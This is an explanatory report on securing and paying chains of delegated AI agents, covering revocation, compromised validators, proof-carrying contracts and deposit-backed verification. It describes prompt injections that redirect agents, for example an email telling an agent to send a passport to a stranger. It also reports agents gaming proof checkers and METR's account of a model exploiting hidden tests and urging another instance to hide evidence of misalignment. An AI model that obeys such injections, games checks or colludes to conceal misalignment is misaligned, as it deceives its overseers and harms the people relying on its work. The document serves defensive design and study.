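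The puzzles show a trade-off between speed and accuracy, though much of it may come from attempts that ran out of time. In urgent mode, 30% of attempts failed and 26% ran out of time. If the failures include the timeouts, the model gave a wrong answer in only 4% of attempts. The same calculation gives 4% in balanced mode, where 14% failed and 10% ran out of time. An outside agent that divides the filings should therefore be careful with short deadlines, because a sub-agent that would have read a scan correctly may not finish.

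In the crisis experiment, one agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything, while the version with a contract finished. Limits can prevent that kind of failure as well as save money.

### Stopping a chain in mid-task

Suppose the company learns at 16:00 that someone has broken into the outside agent's systems. It needs to stop the outside agent, the four sub-agents and the specialist, but it may know about only the outside agent.

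With macaroons, the file server can add "job 001" to a list of cancelled identifiers. Every token in the chain carries that identifier, so all of them stop working. To cancel only one branch, each hand-over needs its own label that the server can look up. Birgisson and colleagues also suggest tokens that last only seconds, or a restriction that requires fresh proof from a revocation service with each request. Both limit the damage if a cancellation arrives late, but the agents then depend on a service staying online.

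In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose building revocation into an operating system for agents. An agent must request any sub-agent from the kernel, the trusted core of the system. The kernel checks that the sub-agent's permissions are a subset of its parent's, limits the sub-agent's lifetime to the time its parent has left, and enforces a maximum depth. Revoking a parent instantly invalidates every agent below it.

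Zou and colleagues argue that their design is secure, but they report no experiments on revocation and acknowledge that they haven't mechanically verified its security properties. Instant revocation would be especially hard to achieve across several firms, because a server that hasn't yet received the cancellation may still accept the token. To address this, AgentCap checks every link in the chain for revocation each time an agent uses the token, but the checker still needs an up-to-date list of revocations.

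Cancelling everything can also be excessive. If only the specialist has misbehaved, revoking the outside agent's authority also stops three sub-agents that are doing good work. Sharif therefore proposes that a system must be able to revoke one agent without ending its principal's session or affecting the principal's other agents. He argues that OAuth does not meet this requirement because revocation applies to the registered application, which may contain many agents. His document is an individual proposal from a security vendor. The Internet Engineering Task Force hosts it but has not endorsed it.

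Software can also revoke authority automatically. AgentCap gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8 and loses 30% of its value with every anomaly, such as a refused request. Three anomalies in a row lower it to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.27. By default, the agent can no longer write after the second and loses all its authority after the third. It needs about 79 normal actions to recover from one anomaly. Across the 23 combinations of settings that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried, an agent lost all its authority after between one and ten anomalies. An attacker could exploit the rule by planting text that makes an honest agent request forbidden files until the system shuts it out.

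Revocation cannot recover text that an agent has already read, and it does not settle who gets paid. If a sub-agent has finished eight rows when the company cancels, the contract should already specify whether the sub-agent is paid for them.

### When an agent in the middle is compromised

Revocation depends on someone noticing a problem. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what happens when nobody notices one. Their pipeline had a supervisor, a researcher that retrieved documents, a validator that approved actions and an executor that carried them out on a database of emails. They used 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and ran the main tests three times.

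One attack replaced the validator with a program that approved every action. Without further checks, all the unsafe actions went through. When the executor also had to check a signed token for the task and consult a separate policy listing what each action may touch, none went through, even though the attacker still controlled the validator.

To find out which of the two checks had worked, Safin and colleagues gave the attacker the secret key for signing tokens and switched on one check at a time. The token check alone stopped no attacks, because the attacker could sign a valid token, while the policy check alone stopped all of them. A signature shows who authorised an action, but not whether they should have. In the running case, someone who steals the file server's key $K$ can create a token for any folder, so the server also needs its own rule that job 001 covers only the filings.

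This doesn't make tokens useless, because Safin and colleagues didn't test an attacker without the key, the kind of attacker tokens are meant to stop. They tested the separate checks only once per task, with one model and one pipeline. The first policy also used the same labels that defined which actions were unsafe, so it could hardly fail. A second policy, written without access to the labels, gave the same protection, but the same team wrote it.

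In a second attack, the researcher retrieved a document that falsely claimed the task already had approval. No unsafe action went through, even without the extra checks, because the validator treated the claim as suspicious. But it also rejected 49.1% of the legitimate tasks. Adding a model that removed such claims before they reached the validator cut that to 7.4%. The validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, and the policy blocked them. The planted claims were easy to spot, so a subtler attack might get past both models and leave only the policy to stop it.

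### Who answers for the third agent

Suppose the specialist invents the figure for filing 7. Each agent in between passes it on, and the finance agent finds it in the final table. The finance agent has a contract only with the outside agent, so the company can hold that agent's operator to the terms. The operator can then make a claim against whoever it hired, and so on down the chain.

To find out which agent is at fault, someone has to reconstruct what each one received. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how context gets lost as one agent summarises a task for the next. The last agent may then act with a valid credential but without the terms of the original request. For example, the finance agent asks for each figure with its currency, the outside agent shortens this to "find the revenue", and the specialist returns a bare number. The outside agent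 is at fault because it left out the currency requirement, while the specialist did what its client asked. To prevent this, each subcontract can include the original terms word for word.

The credentials can help with the reconstruction. A basic macaroon shows which restrictions agents added but not who added them. In AgentCap, each delegator signs its hand-over, so the chain also shows who authorised whom. Finding out who invented the figure requires a record of each agent's output, which neither kind of credential provides.

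Because punishing a short-lived sub-agent achieves nothing, Ye and Tan hold the agent that divided the budget responsible for overspending. The same reasoning could apply to choosing the specialist, because the sub-agent that hired it could have tested it first. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds that several recent proposals agree on preserving the chain, narrowing authority at each hop and tying it to a task, and keeping evidence for an audit. It describes this agreement as an intuition that a few early sources share, not a settled consensus.

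### Crossing into another organisation

The company runs the file server and the payment service, so it can enforce limits there no matter who operates the agents. It can't enforce limits in the outside firm's systems, where the outside agent divides its budget, hires helpers and stores what it reads.

The finance agent can ask the outside agent for a signed policy commitment before it hands anything over. The commitment states a rule that the outside agent's own software will enforce, such as refusing any purchase that would bring total spending above the limit. It also lists the information needed to check that rule, such as the limit, the currency and the amount already spent, and identifies the software that performs the check. The finance agent can then write its credential to match. If the commitment requires a currency and the credential gives only the number 20, both agents can discover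 the mismatch before work begins.

The signature proves that the outside firm made the commitment, but the firm may not enforce it. The firm's check may be faulty, switched off or nonexistent. The finance agent can record a breach and avoid the firm next time, but only if it finds out about the breach.

Sharif proposes that agents keep a log in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. The log would expose later changes if the finance agent regularly received the latest hash. It would not expose actions the outside firm never logged, or entries that were false when the firm made them.

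AgentKernel would let agents from two firms work together using only the permissions that both hold. Each agent would prove its identity through a shared registry. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who stole the registry's signing key could forge any agent's identity. AgentKernel's guarantees also fail if an agent can reach its model, tools or files without going through the kernel. A company cannot easily confirm that another firm has closed every such route.

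Payments are easier to check because a third party can help. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates. In the original version of AP2, an intent mandate records what a user allows an agent to buy and on what conditions. A cart mandate records the user's approval of specific items at a specific price, and a payment mandate shows the payment network that an agent was involved. An employee could sign an intent mandate for one extraction job at up to 20 dollars, valid until 18:00. If the outside agent sent a bill for 200 dollars, anyone processing the payment could compare the bill with the mandate and reject the payment.

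A mandate protects the money only if someone in the payment chain makes that comparison. It doesn't protect the files, because the outside firm can respect the 20-dollar limit and still keep copies of all 40 filings after promising to delete them. For more important documents, the company could require the outside agent to run in an environment the company controls, with outgoing traffic blocked. The firm might refuse, because it would have to entrust its own software to the company.

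## Checking each action against the contract before it runs

The outside firm may refuse to run its agent on the company's machines, and the company can't see what happens on the firm's machines. The two could instead run the agent in a neutral environment that lets it act only within the contract. The environment's software would need to tell allowed actions from forbidden ones.

Checking the work after delivery is enough for counting rows, but it comes too late for spent money or a leaked filing.

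A rule engine, also called a policy engine, applies fixed rules to decide whether each action may run. The broker that Dantuluri and Sundi built is a simple example. Some rules depend on earlier actions, and Bhardwaj points out that ordinary output filters don't monitor invariants over time. For example, a filter that checks each payment separately can't enforce a total budget. Someone must also write the rules in advance and make sure that they never permit a harmful action.

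Alternatively, the delegate can be required to prove that its action keeps the contract. The software then only has to check the proof.

### Proof-carrying code

The idea comes from operating systems, where the kernel can change anything in the computer's memory. Applications sometimes run small programs inside the kernel for speed, for example to pick out the network packets they need. A faulty or malicious program there could overwrite the kernel's data.

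Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed a solution called proof-carrying code:

1. The kernel publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may change.
2. The supplier attaches to its program a formal proof that the program obeys the policy.
3. The kernel checks the proof and, if it is valid, runs the program without monitoring it.

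The kernel's check doesn't depend on who wrote the program or on anyone vouching for it. If someone alters the program in transit, the proof will usually no longer match and the kernel won't run it. If the proof still matches, the altered program also obeys the policy.

This works because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is correct. *Certificate size reduction in Abstraction-Carrying Code* similarly describes the benefit as reducing the recipient's task from proving to checking.

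 The experiments in that 2010 paper also shortened the attached proofs by a factor of 3.35 without making them slower to check.

Early uses of proof-carrying code involved fairly simple properties. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) explains that a compiler can itself prove a property such as memory safety and output the proof with the program. *Safe, Untrusted Agents Using Proof-Carrying Code* applies the method to code that one system receives from another. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified proof checker that runs inside the kernel.

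Nobody can prove in advance that everything an agent built on a language model will do is safe, because its next action depends on what the model writes after reading the latest result. However, the agent can supply a proof for one action at a time.

### From signing to settlement

Ciliberto and colleagues developed this approach in Proof-Carrying Contracts (PC2), published in October 2026. In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent, which may prefer hotels that pay the agency a commission.

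The contract works as follows:

1. **Signing.** The parties agree on clauses that must hold at every moment, a goal, the tools the agent may use and a deadline 30 days away. They also choose a model and a prompt for rating hotels. Both confirm through remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware, that the environment is running the published software. This environment is called the Airlock, and anyone may host it.
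2. **Custody.** The Airlock takes charge of the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee. If either is missing, the contract never starts. The agency's agent runs inside the Airlock and can act on the outside world only through the agreed tools. It can ask the Airlock to send the passport but never sees the contents.
3. **Request.** The agent chooses an action, such as booking a hotel for the first night for up to 900 euros.
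4. **Statement.** The Airlock works out what the agent must prove for that action.
5. **Proof.** The agent writes a proof in Lean, a language for proofs that software can check. It can also get the proof from a separate program.
6. **Check.** If the proof is correct, the Airlock carries out the action and returns the result. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent receives an error message and can try again.
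7. **Settlement or refund.** When the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or the deadline arrives first, the Airlock refunds the fee.

The Airlock has to write the statement itself because an agent could otherwise prove something easier. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents exploited changes to notation in a system for submitting Lean proofs. Such a change can make a difficult statement trivial without altering its visible wording.

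### What the agent has to prove

The travel contract has three clauses. Total spending may not exceed 2,000 euros, only the consulate may receive the passport, and every booked hotel needs a rating of at least 7 out of 10. If $x$ is the record of the task so far, the clauses are

$$
\begin{aligned}
B(x) \iff\ & x.\text{spent} \le 2000\\
&\wedge\ x.\text{discl} \subseteq \{\text{consulate}\}\\
&\wedge\ \forall (h,n,m)\in x.\text{booked}:\ x.\text{rating}(h)\ge 7
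\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\text{discl}$ lists everyone who has received the passport, and $(h,n,m)$ is a booking of hotel $h$ for night $n$ at amount $m$. The goal is a booking for each night and a visa:

$$
\text{Goal}(x) \iff \big(\forall n\in\{1,2,3\}\ \exists h,m:\ (h,n,m)\in x.\text{booked}\big)\ \wedge\ x.\text{visa}=\text{granted}
$$

Each tool comes with a model $D$ of what may happen while it runs. Suppose the agent sees $v$ and wants to use a tool with input $i$. In the simplest case, where nothing changes before the action starts, it must prove

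$$
\forall s:\ \big(\text{View}(s)=v \wedge C(s)\big)\Rightarrow \Big[\exists s'\,D(i,s,s')\ \wedge\ \forall s'\,\big(D(i,s,s')\Rightarrow C(s')\big)\Big]
$$

where $s$ ranges over the possible states of a running contract, and $C$ means that the clauses hold. The agent can't see everything, so it has to consider every state that fits what it sees. For each one, the clauses must survive every outcome that the model allows, including those partway through the action.

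The model must also allow at least one outcome. Otherwise, an action that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, because no outcome could break a clause. The payment tool relies on this condition. Its model covers only states in which the goal holds, so the agent can't collect the fee without proving that it does.

Suppose the agent has spent nothing and wants to book Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for 900 euros. During the booking, recorded spending is either 0 or 900 euros, and nobody receives the passport. Every clause holds in both cases, so the proof is short. If the agent then tries to book the second night for 1,200 euros, spending could reach 2,100 euros. This would exceed the contract's limit, so no valid proof exists that every clause holds. The agent can still book the other two nights for 500 euros each, which brings the total to 1,900.

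The record counts money as spent before the payment provider charges it. Otherwise, the agent could book Aurora and request the 1,200-euro hotel before the first charge arrived. Recorded spending would still be zero, and both bookings would appear to fit the budget. To prevent this, the Airlock records each payment's limit before sending the instruction to the provider. For each payment,

$$
\text{amount charged} \le \text{limit given to the provider} \le \text{limit recorded}
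$$

Adding up the payments shows that total charges can't exceed the recorded total, which the contract caps at 2,000 euros. The Airlock is responsible for recording the limit first, but the provider must keep its charges within the limit it received.

### When the world changes during the proof

Prices, messages and running costs can change while the agent looks for a proof. The Airlock therefore runs a control routine between the agent's actions. This routine can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. The agent's proof must remain valid after a stated number of these control steps. If more steps pass before the action starts, the request expires.

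Ciliberto and colleagues show how the control routine can protect a budget for cloud computing. Let $b$ be the bill so far, $r$ the highest rate at which it can grow, $h$ the time needed to stop the jobs, and $B$ the budget. The contract requires

$$
b+rh\le B
$$

Suppose an agent has spent 17 dollars of a 20-dollar budget, the jobs cost at most 50 cents a minute, and shutting them down takes up to four minutes. The contract reserves 2 dollars for the shutdown, which brings the total to 19. The control routine can use the remaining dollar to let the jobs run for two more minutes before it has to begin shutting them down.

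Ye and Tan's budget limits can stop an agent's next call but can't keep the current one from going over budget. The reserve prevents this only if the highest rate and the stopping time are correct.

### A biased agent and a hijacked one

In the sample session, the agency's agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere because the hotel pays the agency a commission. Belvedere has no rating, so the agent can't prove that the hotel meets the clause. The agent asks for a rating and receives a 5. It asks again, but the Airlock returns the recorded 5, so the agent still can't book the hotel.

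The agent later downloads its email. One message contains a prompt injection telling it to send the passport to a stranger's address. The agent follows the instruction and requests the action. The stranger isn't the consulate, so the statement is false and the Airlock blocks the action.

The Airlock refuses both actions because neither comes with a valid proof. It doesn't detect the commission or the prompt injection, and it doesn't have to judge the agent's motives. The session illustrates the design with schematic proofs and doesn't measure how often a real agent would succeed.

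The agency can still favour itself without breaking the contract. Suppose Belvedere had a rating of 7 and cost 660 euros a night, while a hotel rated 9 cost 400. The agency could book three nights at Belvedere for 1,980 euros and satisfy every clause. To prevent this, the family would need a clause about value for money or an enforceable ban on commissions.

### Two guarantees and their assumptions

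PC2 provides a commitment guarantee and a completion guarantee. The commitment guarantee is that every clause holds from the contract's start until it closes, even during an action and whatever the agent requests. The completion guarantee is that the Airlock starts to pay the agency only if the goal holds at that moment, and ends the contract early only for an agreed reason. It also ensures that if there is a deadline, payment or termination begins by then.

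Neither guarantee ensures that the family gets its trip. An agent that never finds a valid proof won't book a hotel, even though it breaks no clause. The Airlock can start a payment or refund on time, but the payment provider may fail to complete it.

Ciliberto and colleagues have written the definitions and proofs in Lean 4, so software can check that the guarantees follow from the assumptions. It can't check the assumptions themselves, such as that a hotel will honour its bookings. They suggest that, before signing, the parties record who is responsible for each assumption. The table gives a possible assignment for the travel contract.

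| Assumption | How it could fail | Who could answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets the agent "prove" that 2,100 is at most 2,000 | The checker's developers |
| The Airlock follows its published procedure | It checks a booking for 500 euros but sends one for 900 | The Airlock's provider |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | It finds an open internet connection and pays with a stored card | The Airlock's provider |
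| Tool models and records match the world | A payment provider exceeds its limit, or a hotel cancels a confirmed room | The tools' developers, the payment provider and the hotel |
| The control routine keeps the contract safe | It leaves too little time to stop running jobs | The routine's developers |
| The clauses express what the parties want | The hotels meet every clause but are in different cities | The family and the agency |

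The parties can support an assumption with a proof, make someone responsible for it, reduce the risk through testing and monitoring, or accept the risk. Making someone responsible doesn't make the assumption true. For example, a payment provider that promises to refund excess charges can still exceed the limit, and a refund can't undo the disclosure of a passport.

Several safeguards can make a checker error less likely. Lean (2026) lists independent versions of the small program that checks Lean proofs. If the Airlock accepts a proof only when several versions all accept it, one correct version is enough to stop a false proof. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* checks submitted proofs against their specifications and guards against added axioms, which are statements that a proof takes as true. An agent that could add the axiom "2,100 is at most 2,000" could prove that spending 2,100 stays within a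 budget of 2,000.

Isolation lets developers use the same tools with different agents. If the agent can act only through the Airlock, its developers don't have to re-examine the tools whenever the agency changes its model. Isolation doesn't cover the services behind the tools, so a hotel can still cancel a room.

### What rule engines can express

A fixed rule can be stricter than the contract. For example, a limit of 600 euros for each of the three nights keeps the total below 2,000 but rejects a first night at 900, even though two more nights at 500 each would bring the total to only 1,900. PC2 would allow all three bookings because the agent can prove that each fits the remaining budget.

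However, a better rule could do the same by adding each new price to the amount already committed and comparing the total with 2,000. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that a rule engine can enforce the exact requirement if someone has worked it out and software can always decide whether an action meets it. The clauses in the travel contract are simple enough for this. Proofs have an advantage over rules when the requirement depends on facts the agent can't see, or when no program can decide every case.

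PC2 is compared with several rule-based systems, including FORGE, by Palumbo and colleagues. FORGE uses Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from recorded ones, and its rules can refer to past actions and outside information. For example, a rule could allow a booking only if the record contains a rating of at least 7 for that hotel.

FORGE guarantees that the system enforces the rule, but not that the rule is good enough. If the rule's author counts completed charges but forgets pending ones, the family can overspend even though FORGE enforces the rule perfectly. PC2 derives the requirement for each action from the clauses and the tool models, so nobody has to write a separate permission rule. But the family can still overspend if the author of a tool model leaves out pending charges.

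Alignment Contracts, by David and colleagues, uses a language for specifying permitted effects, budgets and disclosures. The language is restricted so that software can always decide whether an event is allowed. The 2,000-euro limit and the passport rule could be written in this language. A machine-checked proof shows that the recorded events satisfy the contract, whatever the agent intends.

That proof covers only the events the language represents, not the meaning of text inside a permitted message. An agent allowed to write to a hotel could include the family's passport number in an ordinary booking request. PC2 prevents this in the travel contract by hiding the passport's contents from the agent, and the same precaution could help a rule engine. It is harder to apply to the filings because the outside agent has to read them to do its work.

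Ciliberto and colleagues describe PC2 as the only approach they compare that requires a separate proof for each action. This is a difference in design, and the comparison doesn't show which system works best in practice.

### Where valid proofs fall short

A valid proof can't fix an incomplete contract. In the earlier example of a flight and a hotel whose dates don't match, the agency could prove that every action complied with the contract and still collect its fee. The formula for the three-night trip has a similar gap. It requires a hotel for each night but doesn't specify a city, so hotels in Rome, Oslo and Lisbon would satisfy it.

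Even when the hotel ratings are recorded, the agency can still submit new photographs and a more flattering description. If these raised Belvedere's rating from 5 to 7, the agent could prove that the booking was allowed, even though the hotel hadn't changed. The contract should therefore specify which evidence the model receives and when new evidence justifies another rating. Keeping the first rating forever would prevent repeated attempts, but it would also preserve any early mistake.

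No general procedure can decide every statement that a PC2 contract might produce, and an agent may not find an existing proof before its request expires. The Airlock then blocks a safe action. If the missing proof is that the goal was met, the agency can finish the work and still lose its fee at the deadline. Reusable tools with proved limits would make this less likely. For example, many contracts can use the same proof that a payment tool never exceeds its stated maximum.

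An agent may also leak what it reads to the outside company that runs its model, even if every tool call complies with the contract. In the running case, that provider could receive the text of all 40 filings. The parties must either accept the provider as a recipient or run the model under controls that keep the provider from reading the text. One option is confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while a program is running.

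For the filings, an Airlock could enforce the 20-dollar limit, restrict reading to one folder and allow messages only to the finance agent. The outside agent could prove that its table has 40 rows, but the row count alone wouldn't prove that a revenue figure is correct. To check the figure, the Airlock would need a trusted record of the correct value or a verdict from an appointed judge. If the judge accepted an invented figure, the proof would be valid even though the table was wrong.

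The current design covers one agent under one contract, so it doesn't yet cover the outside agent's four sub-agents or the specialist that one of them hires. Ciliberto and colleagues leave shared resources and subcontracts to a second paper. They also haven't measured how often agents find the proofs they need, how long this takes or what it costs. They propose that future tests report completed tasks as well as violations, because a system could avoid every violation by refusing every action.

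## Judging finished work, paying for it and settling disputes

At 17:30 the outside agent delivers a table with 40 rows and asks for its 20 dollars. The payment service has enforced the price limit and the file server has restricted the agent to one folder, but neither can verify the figures. The finance agent needs a check it can afford, a way to hold the money until the check is done, and a remedy if the table fails the check.

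### Six ways to check the table

The costs below assume that a clerk earns 30 dollars an hour and takes two minutes to compare a figure with its filing, so each comparison costs a dollar.

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss | Cost for the filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format test | Missing rows, words in place of numbers | Any wrong figure in the right format | Almost nothing |
| Sampling by a clerk | Wrong figures in the rows drawn | Wrong figures in the other rows | 10 dollars for ten rows |
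| A second model as judge | Figures that don't match the cited page | Mistakes that both models make | Model calls for 40 pages |
| Running the task again | Figures on which two agents disagree | Mistakes that both agents make | About 20 dollars |
| Cryptographic proof or hardware attestation | Use of a different model or program | Mistakes by the promised model | Impractical for large models, or special hardware |
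| Full human review | Wrong figures and figures unfit for their purpose | The clerk's own slips | 40 dollars |

With 4 wrong figures among the 40, as in the earlier sampling example, the chance that ten random rows include at least one of them is

$$
1-\frac{\binom{36}{10}}{\binom{40}{10}}\approx 0.70
$$

The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only correct rows. If the company finds a wrong figure in the sample, it knows the table has a problem, but someone still has to check the other 30 rows to find the rest.

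Neither side should be able to influence the draw. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026), an individual's proposal for contracts and payments between agents, chooses which contracts to check in a way that would also work for rows. The company picks a secret random number and sends the outside agent a hash of it before delivery. Once the table arrives, software combines the number with a hash of the table to select the rows. The company can't change its number after seeing the table, and the outside agent doesn't know the number when it writes the table.

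If each row gives a page number, a second model can check all 40 rows by reading only one page per filing. But that page may contain planted instructions for AI readers to approve the figure, so the second model is open to the same attack as the agent whose work it checks.

Having a second agent repeat the task to check the result costs about as much as the original job. The second agent should use a different model, since copies of one model tend to fail together. The contract should also specify how closely the two results must match. Sharma warns that otherwise an honest agent may lose a dispute because the second run differed for ordinary reasons, while a dishonest agent can blame any difference on randomness.

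When work gives the same result every time, the two sides can settle a dispute with less effort by using a method Sharma calls bisection. Both sides record the state of the calculation after each step. They compare the records at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and continue until a single step remains. For a calculation of a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons, and the checker then repeats only the disputed step.

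A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone confirm that a particular model produced an output from a given input, without seeing inside the model. The July version of Sharma's draft put the practical limit at about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far below the size of leading models. Hardware attestation can cover larger models but requires trusting the hardware's maker. Both methods can prove that the promised model read the filings, but it may still have misread them. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a vendor's draft procedure for disputes between agents, also distinguishes between providing a valid cryptographic proof and fulfilling the contract.

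A clerk who reads all 40 filings is the most likely to notice that some figures are in yen, but costs twice as much as the extraction. The finance agent can reduce that cost by running the format test first, having a second model check every row, and then giving the clerk only the rows the model flags plus ten chosen at random.

### Passing the test and missing the purpose

Suppose the contract includes a program to catch errors such as reading thousands as millions. The program accepts any revenue figure within 30% of the firm's revenue for the previous year. An outside agent that can see the program could return last year's figures with small changes and never open the filings. Most rows would pass, but the company would learn nothing about this year's revenue.

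A badly written threshold makes this even easier. If the contract requires 99% of the returned rows to be correct, the agent can return one correct row and score 100%. Sharma therefore requires any job that transforms a given input to have a completeness condition, such as one row for each of the 40 filings.

Hiding the test may not be enough, because a capable model can look for it. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A time horizon of ten hours means a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. In one case, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the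 same setup, and its estimate of the time horizon depended on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. A buyer who looked only at test results would have seen the 270-hour figure.

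OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. A high cheating rate reflects poorly on OpenAI, so the approval gives little reason to doubt that finding. The model's cheating rate on other work is less certain. METR notes that prompts and task wording can affect the rate, and extracting revenue offers fewer chances to exploit a test than writing software does.

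An acceptance test the delegate can see is therefore good evidence only if passing it requires doing the work. The company should keep known answers on machines the delegate can't reach and limit what it reveals after a failed attempt. If the finance agent reports which rows failed and allows unlimited resubmissions, the outside agent can correct those rows and leave the others as guesses.

The judge should receive as little text from the delegate as possible. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, a model tried to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A judging model needs only the figure, the page number and the filing, so the finance agent can remove any message sent with the table.

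But an honest delegate needs to know how its work will be judged before it agrees to a price. Secret criteria would also let a dishonest company invent a reason not to pay. Sharma's July draft had a related flaw. It fixed the web address of the test but not its contents, so a buyer could replace the test after signing, report a failure and keep the work. The September version adds a hash of the contents, which exposes any change. For the filings, the company can state in the contract that a clerk will compare ten random figures with their sources, and keep only the choice of rows secret.

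### How large a deposit must be

With escrow, a third party holds the payment until the check is complete. The delegate can also post a deposit that it loses if someone proves a breach.

Suppose the company has paid in advance and can't recover the money. Four of the filings are poor scans, and the outside agent can save 2 dollars of work by guessing their figures. If $q$ is the chance that someone detects and proves the cheating, $D$ the deposit and $g$ the gain from cheating, the agent expects to lose $qD$. Cheating doesn't pay if

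$$
qD>g
$$

A sample of ten rows gives a $q$ of 0.70 if all four guesses are wrong, so the deposit must exceed 2 / 0.70, or 2.86 dollars. Escrow reduces the deposit needed because the agent also risks its payment. With 20 dollars in escrow and no deposit, the agent's expected loss would be 14 dollars, compared with a saving of 2 dollars.

Sharma's rule covers an agent that does no work at all. Let $P$ be the price, $C$ the cost of honest work, $B$ the deposit and $E$ any part of the price that the agent receives before the check. An honest agent earns $P-C$. A cheat earns $P$ if it escapes detection, but if caught it keeps only $E$ and loses $B$. Honesty pays at least as well when

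$$
P-C\ \ge\ (1-q)P+q(E-B)
\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad
q(P-E+B)\ \ge\ C
$$

The service that holds the money doesn't know the agent's costs. But an agent that expects to make a profit has costs no higher than the price, so the service can use $P$ in place of $C$:

$$
B\ \ge\ \frac{P(1-q)}{q}+E
$$

Sharma acknowledges that the principle is old and cites a source that traces it to Bentham. He adds the term $E$, which raises the required deposit by a dollar for every dollar paid before the check. The table applies the rule to the 20-dollar job, assuming that the delivered work has four wrong figures and that nothing is paid early.

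| Rows the clerk checks | Chance of finding a wrong figure | Deposit needed | Clerk's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | $26.83 | $5 |
| 10 | 70% | $8.57 | $10 |
| 20 | 95% | $1.12 | $20 |
| 40 | 100% | None | $40 |

These deposits are larger than necessary for most cheating, because the rule assumes that the agent saves the full cost of the work. An agent that saved that much by inventing all 40 figures would be very unlikely to escape a sample of ten. The chances hold only if the clerk recognises every wrong figure in the sample and someone settles the dispute in time.

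A common deposit of 10% of the price requires a detection rate of at least 91%, so it is too small for a job where the clerk checks only ten rows.

Deposits also penalise honest mistakes. If an agent reads the filings carefully but misreads one, there is a 25% chance that the clerk will draw that row. If a single error forfeits everything, honest agents will raise their prices or refuse the job. The contract could allow one wrong figure in the sample, but that would cut the chance of rejecting a table with four wrong figures from 70% to 26%. The rule would then require a deposit of about 58 dollars. Withholding 50 cents for each wrong figure is gentler, but it gives the agent less reason to avoid guessing.

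### PACT, a worked protocol

Sharma's September draft turns these ideas into a full procedure. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes such drafts, but this one is not a standard. It expires on 8 March 2027 unless someone updates or replaces it, and Sharma knows of no buyers, sellers or payment services that use it to exchange messages.

In PACT, a facilitator holds the money and applies the agreed rules, while a separate verifier judges the work. The verifier must be independent of both parties, so the company's own clerk wouldn't qualify. Assume that an outside clerk does the check at the same price. For the filings, PACT would work as follows:

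1. **Agreement.** Both sides sign a contract that fixes the price, the deadline, the test, the deposit and the most that the outside agent can lose. The facilitator refuses the contract if the deposit is too small for the declared chance of detection.
2. **Funding.** The company puts 20 dollars in escrow and the outside agent posts 8.57 dollars. A separate fund pays for checking.
3. **Delivery.** The outside agent submits the table with a hash of it and the evidence that the contract requires. Missing evidence counts as a failed check. If no valid delivery arrives by the deadline, the company gets its money back and the agent can lose its deposit.
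4. **Verdict.** The verifier runs the agreed test and signs the result. If the table passes, the facilitator pays the outside agent.
5. **Challenge period.** The facilitator keeps the deposit for a further period, one hour in Sharma's example, during which anyone can submit evidence that the work was faulty. An independent party judges the challenge, and its verdict replaces the earlier one.
6. **Settlement.** If nobody succeeds in a challenge, the outside agent gets its deposit back.

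When a table fails, the facilitator first returns any money still in escrow to the company. It then repays a successful challenger's costs from the checking fund, compensates the company from the deposit, and pays the challenger a reward from what remains. By default, any money left over goes to a destination outside the contract, so that the company can't profit from false challenges.

If the table fails its first check, the company is well protected because all 20 dollars are still in escrow. If the verifier wrongly passes the table and a challenge succeeds after payment, the company can recover only the 8.57-dollar deposit, which leaves it 11.43 dollars short. Its claim uses up the whole deposit, so there is no reward for the challenger. Outside challengers therefore have little reason to look for mistakes, and the outside agent could cheaply pay anyone who found one to keep quiet. Sharma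 admits that a determined seller can buy the silence of a single discoverer. He doesn't let a contract rely on outside challengers alone, and he allows the buyer to bring a challenge too.

The July version offered less protection because it released the payment on delivery and gave a cheated buyer none of the forfeited deposit. In the September version, Sharma lists these faults and his corrections.

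The current draft can still overstate the chance of detection when checks are partial. Under a contract where someone checks every delivery, PACT sets that chance at 100% and requires no deposit. But a clerk who checks only ten rows of every table can miss wrong figures, so for the filings the parties should declare a 70% chance of detection.

PACT also covers subcontracts. If the specialist invents the figure for filing 7, its deposit compensates the agent that hired it, but the outside agent still owes the company the full remedy. Otherwise, the outside agent could pass the job to a shell firm with a one-dollar deposit and offer the company only that dollar as compensation.

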